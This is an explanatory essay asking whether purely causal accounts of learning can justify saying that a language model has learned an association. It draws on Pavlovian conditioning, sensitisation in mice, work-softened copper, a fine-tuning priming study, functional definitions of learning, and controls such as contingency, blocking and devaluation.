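# Can a purely causal account support saying that an AI system has learned an association?

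## What is the difference between learning an association and being affected by a stimulus?

In associative learning, an animal or a person comes to link two things because they have occurred together in its experience. Someone who has often heard "salt and pepper", for example, thinks of pepper on hearing "salt". John Locke coined the phrase "the association of ideas" in 1700, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, and the idea dominated English-speaking theories of mind until the mid-twentieth century. Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to artificial neural networks.

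Many things respond differently to a stimulus after something has happened to them, but few people would call all of those changes learning. They all show causal sensitivity, which means that the system's response varies with a stimulus, for whatever reason. A learned association is a narrower notion. It is a link between two items that a system acquires because of how the items were related in its experience, and through which one item brings up the other. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the narrower notion adds and whether causes and effects alone can supply it. Researchers can usually assume that a dog has some sort of mind, but whether an AI system has one is part of the dispute.

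### Four changed responses

The textbook case is a dog that salivates at a bell. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927) described a lecture demonstration with a metronome. On several earlier occasions, an experimenter had sounded the metronome and then immediately presented food. In the demonstration, the dog began to salivate nine seconds after the beats started and produced eleven drops in 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. The order of sound and food mattered a great deal. Pavlov's colleague Krestovnikov 374 times set off an electric buzzer a few seconds after feeding a dog, and got no reflex. When the buzzer came before the food, a single pairing was enough to establish one.

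Animals can also become more responsive in general, without any pairing of two stimuli. Psychologists call this sensitisation. In *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting in mice*, Trott, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) gave one group of mice ten shocks over two days without playing any sound. When these mice first heard a burst of white noise, they ran and darted far more than mice that had only spent time in the chamber, and more than mice whose shocks had each followed the noise. Pairing noise with shock therefore cannot have caused the running, and may even have reduced it. Freezing, by contrast, was highest in the mice that had received the pairings. The sensitisation was not completely general, since a pure tone set off much less darting than the noise did.

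Repeated bending can make a copper wire easier to bend, but only if the wire starts out hard. Winter (1983), in *Cyclic Plasticity of Pure Metals*, explains that repeated straining may soften a copper crystal that earlier deformation has hardened, but hardens a crystal that has been annealed (softened by heat treatment). Huggard (1970) gives the same rule for pure metals in general. The straining rearranges dislocations, the faults in the crystal whose movement lets it deform. Once a hard wire has softened this way, the same force bends it further than before.

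A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that persist from one input to the next. The network also computes temporary values, called activations, for each input. In next-token training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model.

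Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models of this kind on invented passages. One, a fanciful text about hurricanes, ended by saying that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers inserted the passage into 20 to 40 consecutive small batches of training text. To measure "memorisation", they gave the model the original passage up to its last word and divided the probability of "vermilion" after training by its probability before. To measure "priming", they computed the same ratio for other prompts about colour and averaged the results. Training can raise both measures. Asked to complete a sentence on the colour of polluted water, the trained model answered that it is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also described sand and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues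 tested 1,320 passages and found priming in three families of models, mostly where the key word's probability in its passage had been below about one in a thousand before training. On prompts about an unrelated theme, such as countries or jobs, the key word became only slightly more likely.

In all four cases, the stimulus now shifts the response in a way it did not before. Most people would add that the dog has learned an association and the wire has not, but it is harder to find the fact that justifies adding this. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, thought that inanimate things acquire habits too. He called the philosophy of habit "a chapter in physics" first of all, and quoted with approval the French writer Léon Dumont, whose examples of habit included a garment that comes to fit its wearer, a lock that works better with use and a paper that folds more easily the second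 time. On that view, the nervous system is one material among others, though a very plastic one.

The mice may well have learned an association, but with something other than the noise. In a companion experiment, mice froze more and more in the ten seconds before each noise began, which Trott and colleagues read as learned fear of the chamber. A mouse can link the chamber with shock without linking the noise with shock, so anyone who says a system has learned an association has to at least name both of the items. Researchers also dispute whether sensitisation is ever free of learned fear. *Modulation of physiological reflexes by pain* reports both the proposal that foot shocks enlarge the startle response in a simple, unlearned way and the objection that pain itself causes fear, which then enlarges the response. *Habituation, sensitization, and Pavlovian conditioning* (Çevik, 2014) argues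 that associations form only when a sensitising influence from the food or shock stops the animal from growing used to the signal. If so, sensitisation also plays some part in the dog's learning.

The language model seems to show both patterns. Its answer of "vermilion" after the joy passage looks like a specific link, while its answer of "vermilion" for sand looks more like the result of becoming more likely to give that answer in general. Even the first result is ambiguous, because the memorisation test reuses the original wording. A model that had linked joy with vermilion would pass the test, but so would a model that had merely become likely to complete that passage with that word.

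### What conditioning links

Pavlov's procedure is now called classical conditioning. An unconditioned stimulus provokes a response without training; food in a dog's mouth, for example, causes salivation within one or two seconds. A conditioned stimulus starts out neutral and comes to provoke a response after being paired with an unconditioned one. Even the sight of food can be a conditioned stimulus. Pavlov reports that another physiologist, Zitovich, raised puppies on milk alone and found that they salivated at the sight of bread and meat only after they had eaten these foods several times.

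In operant conditioning, the consequences of an animal's behaviour change what it does next. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when a cat pulled a string or pressed a lever. The cats clawed about, triggered the mechanism by accident, and escaped faster on later trials. Thorndike generalised this finding as the law of effect, which holds that satisfaction after a response strengthens its connection with the situation, while discomfort weakens it.

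Neither procedure establishes what has become connected with what. David Hume, writing in the eighteenth century, thought that association connects ideas. If two impressions resemble each other, occur close together or stand as cause and effect, the idea of one will later tend to bring on the idea of the other. Pavlov offered a physiological counterpart, in which new nervous connections join areas of the brain that were active together. The behaviourists wanted a psychology of observable events only, so they still used the word "association", but for a direct link between a physical stimulus and a bodily response. Pavlov is hard to classify because he described conditioned reflexes as links between external stimuli and reactions, but explained them in terms of centres in the brain.

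The two pictures are now known as the stimulus–stimulus theory and the stimulus–response theory. In the first, the bell makes the dog salivate by activating an inner stand-in for food. In the second, the bell triggers salivation directly. Both theories fit a dog that drools at a bell. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) describes the usual test, which is to make the food or drink worthless to the animal after training and see whether it still responds to the signal. Thirsty crickets that had been given an odour together with water four times lost their preference for the odour once they had drunk their fill. Control experiments ruled out the explanation that full crickets simply stop exploring. Crickets given the same four trials on each of three days kept seeking the odour even when full. So the same response, in the same species, seems to depend on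 a stand-in for water early in training and on a more direct route later. There is at least one other possibility. According to *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, a rat may link a tone with the general value of a reward, without recalling the particular food or having a fixed response to the tone.

Modern philosophers mostly follow Hume in reserving "association" for a link between mental states. *Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines that link in purely causal terms. Two concepts are associated when activating one reliably activates the other, with no further mental step in between. A person in whom the concept "green" activates the concept "toucan" need not believe that toucans are green, or believe anything about toucans. A purely causal account is therefore unlikely to have difficulty with the link itself, but it does have difficulty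 justifying calling the linked items concepts, ideas, or representations of food, when they might be mere stages in a process.

Training slowly changes a language model's weights, but the model can also adjust to examples or information in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how a model can predict "B" after the sequence "ABABA" by using induction heads, components that search for an earlier "A" and work with others that pick up the token after it. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) treats such adjustment as the rapid forming of associations between tokens. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) also finds parallels with animal conditioning, but calls the animal's learning a dynamic, iterative process and the model's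 use of its prompt a static, one-shot inference. Once the prompt is gone, the weights hold no trace of it, whereas a conditioned dog still salivates at the stimulus the next day.

### Bare and structured causal accounts

People who doubt that a machine has learned an association often call its behaviour "merely mechanistic", but "mechanistic" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean described in causal terms, without mental vocabulary. Pavlov insisted on this kind of description when he wrote that there was no need to consider the dog's subjective states. It can also mean explained by the parts of a mechanism and what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the insides of neural networks, use the word this way. Under Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition, such research must find causal mechanisms among the model's intermediate states, so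 testing only inputs and outputs does not qualify. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires explanations to identify the processes that produce a phenomenon, rather than statistical correlations or general laws.

"Mechanistic" can mean avoiding mental terms or describing a mechanism, and a description can do either without the other. "The bell now causes salivation" avoids mental terms but describes no mechanism. "The bell revives a memory of food, and the memory causes salivation" uses a mental term to describe a mechanism, if only in outline. So someone who complains that mechanistic description leaves out association might be objecting to the missing mental words or to the missing inner parts, and these objections call for different replies.

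The term "causal account" is ambiguous in a similar way. A bare causal account is only the claim that a stimulus causes or shifts a response. It fits the dog, the mouse, the wire and the model equally well, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. A structured causal account adds how the link arose, what inner states carry it and how it would behave under other conditions, and it can do so without mental terms. For the dog, it would include the earlier pairings, the new connections in the brain, and the fact that the same buzzer and food in the opposite order would not have produced the link.

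A structured causal account does not settle the matter by itself, because a metallurgist can give one for the wire. The wire has a history of straining, its internal arrangement of dislocations carries the change, and bending would have hardened it had it started out annealed. But it seems to lack a second item, since bending has changed how it responds to bending. The mouse has met two items, shock and noise, but never together before the test. Joy and vermilion did occur together in the model's training text, but it remains to be shown that this pairing, rather than the repetition of "vermilion" alone, accounts for the later answers. Some psychologists think a definition of learning requires only facts of this sort about the environment and behaviour. Others look for an inner state that represents something and can misrepresent it, and some philosophers doubt that any list of causes would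 be enough.

### Why the attribution matters

The distinction matters partly because the two descriptions predict different behaviour. If a dog has learned to link the metronome with food, another signal paired with the metronome should also come to cause some salivation. Frolov, also working with Pavlov, tested this by repeatedly showing a dog a black square, taking it away, and sounding the metronome fifteen seconds later, without giving any food. By the tenth showing, the square drew five and a half drops of saliva. An account that says only that the metronome causes salivation gives no reason to expect this. For the language model, a link between joy and vermilion predicts that the colour will turn up when someone asks about joy in new words. It may also predict some effect in the other direction, from vermilion to joy, although associations in people often run more strongly in the order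 in which they were learned. A general readiness to answer "vermilion" predicts that the model will call a beach vermilion too. The difference matters in practice to anyone who fine-tunes a model to teach it one fact.

The other reason is that philosophers usually define association as something mental. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They treat an association as a transition between mental states, so saying that a model has associations in their sense implies that it has mental states. Someone else may say that a model has associations and mean only that one activation pattern reliably leads to another, which is a much weaker claim.

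Causal explanations also serve as arguments against crediting models with minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two arguments of this kind. One points to failures of generalisation, where a model's success disappears when the test changes. The other explains the model's behaviour through a causal history that doesn't mention mental states. The paper concludes that both can weaken the case for a mind but neither refutes it, since a causal explanation counts against a mental description only if the two compete. The fact that a model was trained to predict the next token leaves open whether it acquired associations in the process.

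## Can learning be defined by causes and effects alone?

Scientists have defined learning in dozens of ways. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collects examples from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning. The two kinds most relevant here are functional and mechanistic. Functional definitions treat learning as a change in behaviour caused by regularities in the environment, while mechanistic definitions treat it as a change inside the system caused by experience. Both kinds define learning by its causes and effects, and neither has to mention a mind.

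The simplest functional definition counts every effect of experience on behaviour as learning. Critics have long complained that this is too broad. A loud bang makes people jump, and someone who sprains an ankle walks more slowly afterwards, but few people would say that the jump or the limp was learned.

### The three parts of the functional definition

In 2013 the psychologists Jan De Houwer, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors proposed a stricter version. They define learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. Anyone who says that an animal has learned something is then claiming that its behaviour changed, that its environment contained a regularity, and that the regularity caused the change.

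They use "behaviour" for any response that someone could observe. This includes pressing a lever, salivation, electrical activity in the brain, and even a conscious thought, which only the thinker can observe. It excludes processes that are unobservable by definition and properties that are not responses, such as an organism's physical make-up. The formation of an association in memory is a hidden process that might explain why the behaviour changed, so it is not itself an instance of learning.

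A regularity is anything more than a single stimulus or piece of behaviour at a single moment. It can be the same stimulus recurring, or two stimuli occurring together, even if only once. A single loud bang is not a regularity, so the jump it causes is not learned. If a light comes on with the bang and the person later flinches at the light, that can be learning, because two stimuli occurred together. Pavlov's dogs could likewise learn from a single pairing of buzzer and food. The rule seems a little arbitrary in borderline cases, since being jumpy after explosions counts as learning if it happens because there were two of them, but being jumpy for an hour after just one does not.

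When De Houwer and colleagues say that a regularity causes a change in behaviour, they mean only that the behaviour depends on the regularity, whatever process connects them. They take this notion of cause from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Johansson (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, traces it back to the physicist Ernst Mach, who wanted science to describe how events depend on one another instead of looking for mechanical causes. The cause also need not be present just before the behaviour changes. If something that happened last week alters what a rat does today, a mechanist will look for a trace that lasted the week, but a functional researcher can report the dependence without identifying what connects the two events.

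If learning is defined by its causes and effects, nobody can observe it directly. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and they lose this reflex as they grow. The loss counts as learning if it happens because things have touched their palms many times, but not if the brain simply matures on a genetic timetable. To find out which is true, a researcher would in principle have to vary how often babies' palms were touched and keep everything else the same.

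Under De Houwer and colleagues' definition, the change does not have to be an improvement. A well-known machine-learning definition from 1997, which Barron and colleagues reproduce, counts a program as learning only if experience improves its performance at some set of tasks. The language model that began to call sand vermilion had become worse at describing beaches, but De Houwer and colleagues could still say it had learned, if their definition applied to machines.

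Their definition adds a history and a counterfactual to a bare causal account. The counterfactual is that the behaviour would not have changed without the regularity. The result is a structured causal account that deliberately leaves out inner states.

### Association without an inner link

De Houwer and colleagues classify learning by the kind of regularity that causes it. They call learning non-associative when the recurrence of one stimulus changes behaviour. This category includes sensitisation and also habituation, in which a response weakens because a stimulus keeps recurring. In classical conditioning, a relation between stimuli changes behaviour, and in operant conditioning, a relation between behaviour and a stimulus changes behaviour. Because sensitisation counts as learning under this classification, the mice that ran from a noise after ten shocks had learned something, provided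 that the repetition of the shocks mattered, even if they had not linked the noise with anything.

On a purely causal definition, associative learning is an effect of paired events on behaviour. Suppose a dog salivates at a light that has regularly come before food. Calling this classical conditioning means that the pairing caused the dog to salivate at the light, and that food alone would not have. An experimenter can test this by presenting the light and the food just as often, but apart. The claim is not about a link between light and food inside the dog.

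The history of psychology provides a reason to leave the formation of links out of the definition of learning. Until the early 1970s many researchers equated classical conditioning with the unconscious formation of links between stimulus and response. Experiments then found little sign that adults could be conditioned without being aware of how the events were related. In 1974 William Brewer concluded that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans, and many psychologists lost interest in the subject. But people did respond differently after stimuli had been paired. Brewer's evidence counted against one explanation of this effect, and researchers who had built that explanation into their definition of conditioning concluded that the effect did not exist either.

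Some psychologists, including De Houwer, now suspect that conditioning in people often works through propositions. A person who sees a light and then receives a shock may come to believe that the light signals the shock, and feel afraid because of that belief. This proposal would contradict itself if "conditioning" meant the formation of an associative link, but under the functional definition it is a hypothesis that experiments can test.

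Language is a harder case. "A light will be followed by a shock" and "a light will not be followed by a shock" both pair the words "light" and "shock", but they have very different effects on someone attached to electrodes. De Houwer and colleagues answer that other regularities, here a long history of using language, alter what a pairing does, which they call moderated learning. They admit that nobody knows exactly which earlier experiences are needed, so their answer proposes research more than it explains the difference.

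The same answer could apply to the language model that read about joy and vermilion. The passage put the two words together, and its effect on the model presumably depended on the enormous amount of text the model had already trained on. The functional definition leaves open whether the model processed the sentence as a statement about what people associate with joy or only as a run of neighbouring words, because that is a question about mechanism.

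### Genes, robots and language models

The 2013 definition applies only to organisms. De Houwer and Hughes (2022), in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, extended it to any system whose way of behaving toward a stimulus changes because of regularities in its environment. Johansson explains that the basic event in the extended definition is a state transition, such as a rat's change from exploring to pressing a lever, and that a behaviour is a state transition in relation to one or more stimuli. The organism is replaced by a system, which is a set of states that an observer picks out to describe such changes. The boundaries between systems therefore depend partly on what the observer wants to study.

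The Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* gives two examples of learning. The genes of a corn plant may respond to dehydration by making its cells retain more water, so learning by the genes makes the whole plant more resistant to drought. A fish at the front of a school may learn to avoid a shipwreck where it keeps meeting sharks. The fish at the back avoid the wreck only because they follow the fish ahead, so the school has learned to avoid it even though most of its members have not.

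The machine example is a robot that learns to get around obstacles. Its learning depends on how its algorithm responds to the environment, though researchers can also study the robot and the algorithm separately. Learning by the part can thus help explain learning by the whole, as in the corn plant. But the example does not imply that a robot stores information the way an animal does. De Houwer told the Association for Psychological Science that different systems probably use different mechanisms, and described the definition as "mechanism-free" for that reason. The definition still does not count every response to the environment as learning. A thermostat that turns the heating on when a room cools has not learned unless some regularity has changed how it responds to cold.

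Johansson gave OpenNARS for Applications, a reasoning system, tasks of the kind that psychologists give to animals. In the simplest, it had to choose one stimulus over another on the basis of feedback, and it reached 100% correct responses. It also adjusted when the correct choice was reversed midway, and it learned to pick between stimuli according to a cue that kept changing. Johansson describes this as operant conditioning, in the functional sense, because relations between the program's behaviour and the consequences changed what it did. But the program learns by forming hypotheses and applying rules of inference, which hardly fits the philosophers' picture of association as one state activating another with no step in between.

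A language model can qualify as learning in more than one way, depending on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. If the system includes both the model and the program that trains it, its environment is the training text, and regularities in that text change its answers. If the system is a finished model with fixed weights, its environment is the prompt. A model that predicts "B" after "ABABA" because the pattern has recurred has changed its response because of a regularity in the prompt. The functional definition doesn't require the change to last for any particular time, so in-context learning seems to count.

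De Houwer and Hughes distinguish learning from programming a system. An engineer who wrote new numbers directly into a model's weights to make it answer "vermilion" would be programming it. Fine-tuning is less clear-cut, since an engineer chooses the text and starts the process. But the model's resulting answers depend on regularities in the text, so learning is the better description.

### Learning that does not show

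Mechanistic definitions place the change inside the learner. The psychologist Michael Domjan defines learning as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour that involves specific stimuli or responses and results from experience with those or similar ones. S. J. Lachman defines it as a process in which sensory contact with the environment produces a relatively stable modification of the relations between stimuli and responses. Lachman insists on distinguishing the process from its product, the changed behaviour. Both definitions make it doubtful that in-context learning counts as learning, since it leaves no lasting change in the model.

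These definitions can separate learning from tiredness, injury or a loss of motivation, which may also change what an animal does. But they require someone to find the inner change. This is hard in animals, so researchers often go back to observing behaviour, even though by their own account it can change without learning and stay the same after learning. A language model is easier to inspect, because its developers can compare every weight before and after training. Almost any training changes the weights, though, so the comparison shows that something inside the model changed, but not whether the model linked joy with vermilion.

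The best-known evidence for looking inside the learner comes from a maze experiment that Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food and kept making many errors, although *Tell me why* notes that it improved a little, perhaps because getting out of the maze was a small reward. The third group first found food on day eleven, and its errors dropped sharply on day twelve, as Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes. It caught up with the group that had found food from the start, and even ran the maze faster.

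*Predictive Learning and Human Potential* explains that if the rats had learned nothing in the first ten days, they should have improved gradually once the food appeared, as the always-fed rats had at the beginning. Their sudden improvement suggests that they had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning. Tolman thought the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze, and later writers often present the idea as a break with behaviourism. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading distorts Tolman's article on the subject by interpreting it in terms of later psychology. The experiment alone establishes only that the early days in the maze affected what the rats did later, not that they had a map.

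De Houwer and colleagues use that point in their reply. The layout of the maze was a regularity, the rats' behaviour on day twelve depended on it, and a functional cause can act across a gap in time. The food was a condition that determined when the effect appeared. Experimenters can investigate such effects without looking inside the rat. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes a study by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze before any reward was available and others only got used to being confined. The kind of early exposure significantly affected how the rats learned once there was a reward.

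This reply works for the rats that eventually got food. It works less well for a rat that an experimenter takes out of the maze on day ten and never puts back. That rat has had the same experience as the others and has presumably undergone the same inner change, but its behaviour never shows it. De Houwer and colleagues hold that one can say learning has taken place only after observing a change in behaviour at least once. This is a sensible rule about evidence, but as an account of what learning is, it has the strange result that whether the rat learned anything by day ten depends on whether someone feeds it on day eleven.

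The psychologist José Burgos raises this problem of "behavioural silence". He suggests training several sea slugs, immobilising some of them, and comparing what happens in the neurons of both groups. If the inner processes are similar, the immobilised slugs have learned as well, although they cannot show it by moving. De Houwer and colleagues have an answer, because they count neural activity as behaviour. If the immobilised slug's neurons respond differently to a touch after training, its behaviour has changed in their sense. This answer does not cover a slug that nobody touches again, because its neurons have no touch to respond to.

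The same broad notion of behaviour fits neural networks well. A model's activations are observable responses to an input, so they could count as behaviour, while its weights seem to be part of its make-up. The probability a model assigns to "vermilion" would also count as behaviour, even if the model never produces the word. Researchers can copy a trained model and try thousands of prompts on it, and so find many changes that would stay hidden in a rat.

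Burgos also wants a definition that covers inorganic machines. Many behavioural definitions mention only living things. Neurobiological definitions disagree about whether learning requires a nervous system, but they also leave out inorganic machines. Computational definitions cover machines, but Burgos thinks it premature to assume that all learning is computation. Burgos therefore sketches learning as a causal interaction between processes in the environment and processes inside an abstract "minimal learner", which might be an animal, a bacterium, a plant or a machine. This structured causal account includes inner states but uses no mental vocabulary.

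Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, argue that De Houwer and Hughes have defined learned behaviour, which is the product of learning, rather than learning itself. They propose that a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change as a result, altering its "behavioral potential" and its reactions to that information. The rat that never returns to the maze has learned by this standard, because it would run the maze better if someone put food there. This seems to be the right correction. It makes the functional definition less simple, since an observer now has to judge what a system would do in situations that never arise, but researchers make the same kind of judgement when they call sugar soluble.

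### Does a bent wire learn?

The 2013 definition applies only to organisms, so it excludes language models as well as the hardened copper wire that softens as someone bends it back and forth. The definition to test is therefore the extended one.

The wire seems to meet every part of the definition. Its change from straight to bent is a state transition in relation to a stimulus, the force on it. The repeated bending is the simplest sort of regularity, one stimulus at several moments. The regularity also causes the change, as a metallurgist could confirm by bending some wires more often than others. By the definition, this is a case of sensitisation.

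De Houwer and Hughes mean to keep learning apart from damage, but no clause of their definition clearly excludes wear. The regularity clause excludes sudden damage such as a sprained ankle, which comes from one event at one moment, whereas wear builds up through repetition. A defender might say that bending alters the wire's make-up and not its way of responding, but learning also alters the make-up of a brain or the weights of a network. Or perhaps the total strain is the real cause, and repetition is only how it was delivered. That could be true of a fraying rope, but it does not seem true of the copper, because the earlier deformation hardened it and repeated straining then softened it.

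One response is to accept that the wire does learn, in a very thin sense, and that the interesting differences are between kinds of learning. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* objects that scientists speak of "learning" in animals but use lesser words for quantitatively indistinguishable processes in slime moulds or materials. Dumont, who gave the examples of a well-worn lock and garment, would have agreed.

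The alternative is to add a clause. Lachman's definition requires contact with the environment through the senses. This rules out the wire, but it is hard to say what senses a text-only language model has. Davies, in *What is Learning?*, treats learning as a matter of degree. Two marks of a good example are that the system's informational state or processing changes and that the change is for the purpose of more effective future action. Wear has no such purpose, and the purpose of training a language model seems to belong to its developers. The information clause in the definition by Lövdén and colleagues suits the model better, since training extracts information from text. But they concede that the term "information" raises difficult problems. The dislocations in a bent wire carry some information about how it was bent, so anyone using the clause would need to explain why the wire does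 not process that information.

Even if the wire counts as a learner, it has not undergone classical conditioning, because only one stimulus was involved. The functional definition can therefore clearly distinguish the wire from Pavlov's dog, but it is less reliable for materials in general. Some nickel-titanium alloys take on a new shape if someone holds them bent while heating them to around 500 °C. If a wire made of such an alloy is later deformed when cold, gentle heat restores the set shape. Heating the wire without holding it bent would not have set that shape, nor would bending it cold. Pairing heat with a bend has changed how this wire responds to heat, so it technically meets the extended definition of conditioning, though few people would say that it associates heat with the bend.

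### One effect, several possible mechanisms

As the example shows, the functional definition distinguishes changes that depend on a pairing from changes that depend on one stimulus being repeated, and both from changes that come from maturation or a single shock. It applies whether or not anything inside the system represents either of the paired events, so it can treat a dog, a reasoning program and a piece of metal alike.

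Research on the spinal cord illustrates how much the functional definition leaves open. According to *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, neural systems in the spinal cord are sensitive to relations between stimuli, and training has lasting effects that appear when trained and untrained animals are tested under the same conditions. Some sceptics accept these results but think that training only modifies an existing response tendency and does not form an association. Under the functional definition, they have no reason to withhold the term "classical conditioning", because the pairing of stimuli did cause the change. They can still reasonably ask whether a new link has formed, but that is a question about mechanism.

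The same issue arises within one species in the experiment on thirsty crickets. Early in training, the crickets' response to an odour depended on whether they still wanted water, but after more training it did not. The functional definition groups both stages as effects of pairing the odour with water. De Houwer and colleagues see this as an advantage, since researchers can first establish when pairing changes behaviour and then use the results to choose between theories of how it does so. The test on crickets that had drunk their fill is an example of a result that can be used this way.

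Suppose an experiment showed that the language model's new answers depended on the pairing of joy with vermilion, and that repeating "vermilion" alone would not have produced them. The functional definition would then justify saying that the model had learned, and had even learned associatively in De Houwer's sense. It would not justify saying that the model had a learned association, because that requires a link between the two items, and the model might instead have stored a statement from which it infers the answer.

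## Which experiments separate an association from a general change in responsiveness?

As with the dog, the light and the food, the simplest test for an association is to present the same two stimuli equally often, but apart. For the language model, an experimenter could fine-tune a second copy on passages that mention joy and vermilion just as often, but never together.

Researchers often settle for a weaker control, which leaves out the second stimulus altogether. *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* (2026), a paper on networks of protein-like material, builds this comparison into a definition. A system shows "associative modification" if

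p(response | stimulus a, history of a paired with b) ≠ p(response | stimulus a, history of a)

The system must therefore respond to a differently after encountering a together with b than after encountering a alone. But these two histories differ both in whether a and b were paired and in whether b occurred at all. A mouse that runs from a noise merely because it has received shocks would meet this condition. To isolate the effect of the pairing, the comparison history must also contain b, just as often but at different times from a.

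### Contingency

Unpaired presentation also has a flaw, which the American psychologist Robert Rescorla pointed out in 1967. If shocks never come near a tone, the tone reliably signals a period without shock. A rat could learn that the tone means safety and become calmer when it sounds. The unpaired rats would then respond less than rats that had learned nothing, so comparing them with the paired rats would exaggerate how much the paired rats had learned.

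Rescorla proposed the truly random control, in which the experimenter schedules the signal and the outcome independently of each other. They sometimes coincide by chance, but the outcome is no more and no less likely during the signal than at other times. The relevant quantity is the contingency:

contingency = P(outcome | signal) − P(outcome | no signal)

Here P(outcome | signal) is the probability of the outcome while the signal is present, and P(outcome | no signal) is its probability the rest of the time. The contingency is positive in ordinary conditioning and zero in the random control. It is negative in the unpaired control, so the signal can come to mean safety.

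In 1968 Rescorla tested whether rats are sensitive to contingency or only to the number of pairings. The rats had learned to press a bar for food, and the more they feared a two-minute tone, the less they pressed while it sounded. For several groups, the probability of a shock during a tone was 0.4. The probability of a shock in a two-minute stretch without the tone was 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or zero, depending on the group, so the contingency, which is the difference between the two probabilities, was 0, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. All these groups received about the same number of pairings of tone and shock. The rats with a contingency of zero showed hardly any fear of the tone, and fear grew as the contingency rose. Another group received shocks with a probability of 0.1 during the tone and none outside it. These rats came to fear the tone, although they received only about a quarter as many pairings as the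 group with a contingency of zero.

The result counts against the idea that each pairing simply strengthens a link a little. Sensitisation cannot explain it either, because the rats that received the most shocks were among those that feared the tone least.

### Blocking

At about the same time, the psychologist Leon Kamin found that an animal may learn almost nothing about a signal even when shock follows it every time. Kamin gave rats sixteen trials in which a noise ended in a shock, then eight in which the noise and a light came on together before the same shock. When he later presented the light alone, the rats went on pressing for food almost as usual. Rats that had received only the eight trials with noise and light together nearly stopped pressing when they saw the light, so the earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light.

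Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that explains this. It gives each signal an associative strength, V, and after each trial the strength of every signal that was present changes as follows:

change in V = ab(L − sum of V)

The number a reflects how noticeable the signal is, and b how effective the outcome is, so ab acts as a learning rate. L is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is zero on trials when the outcome does not occur. The sum of V is the combined strength of all the signals present, or how strongly they already predict the outcome. An animal therefore learns more from a surprising outcome than from an expected one. The rule does not specify what V corresponds to inside the animal.

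Suppose ab is 0.5, L is 1, and signal A comes before the outcome on five trials. Each trial closes half the remaining gap, so the strength of A rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.938 and 0.969. On the sixth trial, A and a new signal B appear together before the same outcome. B starts at zero, so the combined strength is 0.969 and B gains only 0.5 × (1 − 0.969), or about 0.016. Without the five earlier trials, the combined strength would have been zero and B would have gained 0.5. B has occurred with the outcome once in both cases, but it gains about thirty times as much without the earlier trials.

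The rule also explains the random control if the chamber itself counts as a signal. If a shock comes on every trial, and the trials alternate between the chamber alone and the chamber with a tone, the chamber has a strength of 0.5 after the first trial. On the second, chamber and tone each gain 0.25. Another trial without the tone brings the chamber to 0.875. When the tone returns, the combined strength is 1.125, which is more than L, so both signals lose about 0.063 and the tone falls to 0.188. The tone then loses a quarter of its strength each time it appears and ends up near zero, even though a shock has always followed it. Because the tone has some strength early on, a short experiment with a random control may produce a few responses even in an animal that learns exactly as the rule describes.

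Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published a rule of the same form in 1960 for training simple artificial neural networks. These networks also show blocking, so blocking alone is poor evidence of a mind. Blocking is also less reliable than the rule predicts. In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported fifteen failed attempts to replicate it. In people, blocking becomes stronger if they first learn that the effects of two causes add up. This suggests that people sometimes show blocking because they reason that B probably does nothing if A and B together produce no more than A did alone.

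The rule counts trials and ignores the time between them, which may be a mistake. *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study suggesting that the time between rewards, not the number of repetitions, determines how much the brain learns about a signal. If that holds generally, experimenters comparing a paired group with a control group need to match the timing of the rewards as well as their number.

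### Devaluation

A response can depend on contingency and show blocking both when the signal calls up the outcome and when it triggers the response directly. Devaluation tests, such as the one on crickets that had drunk their fill, are meant to separate these two cases. If the response to the signal weakens once the outcome has lost its value, the signal must have acted through some state that depends on the outcome's current value to the animal.

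Peter Holland and Rescorla reported a test of this kind in 1975. Hungry rats became more active at a signal for food. The researchers then either fed the rats until they were full or spun them at high speed after they had eaten, which put them off the food. Both treatments reduced the response to the signal. The researchers also trained rats with a second signal that came before the food signal but never before food itself. Devaluing the food did not reduce the response to this second signal, so the rats had learned to respond to it, but probably not through a link to the food. An animal may therefore have learned something from a pairing even if devaluation doesn't change its response.

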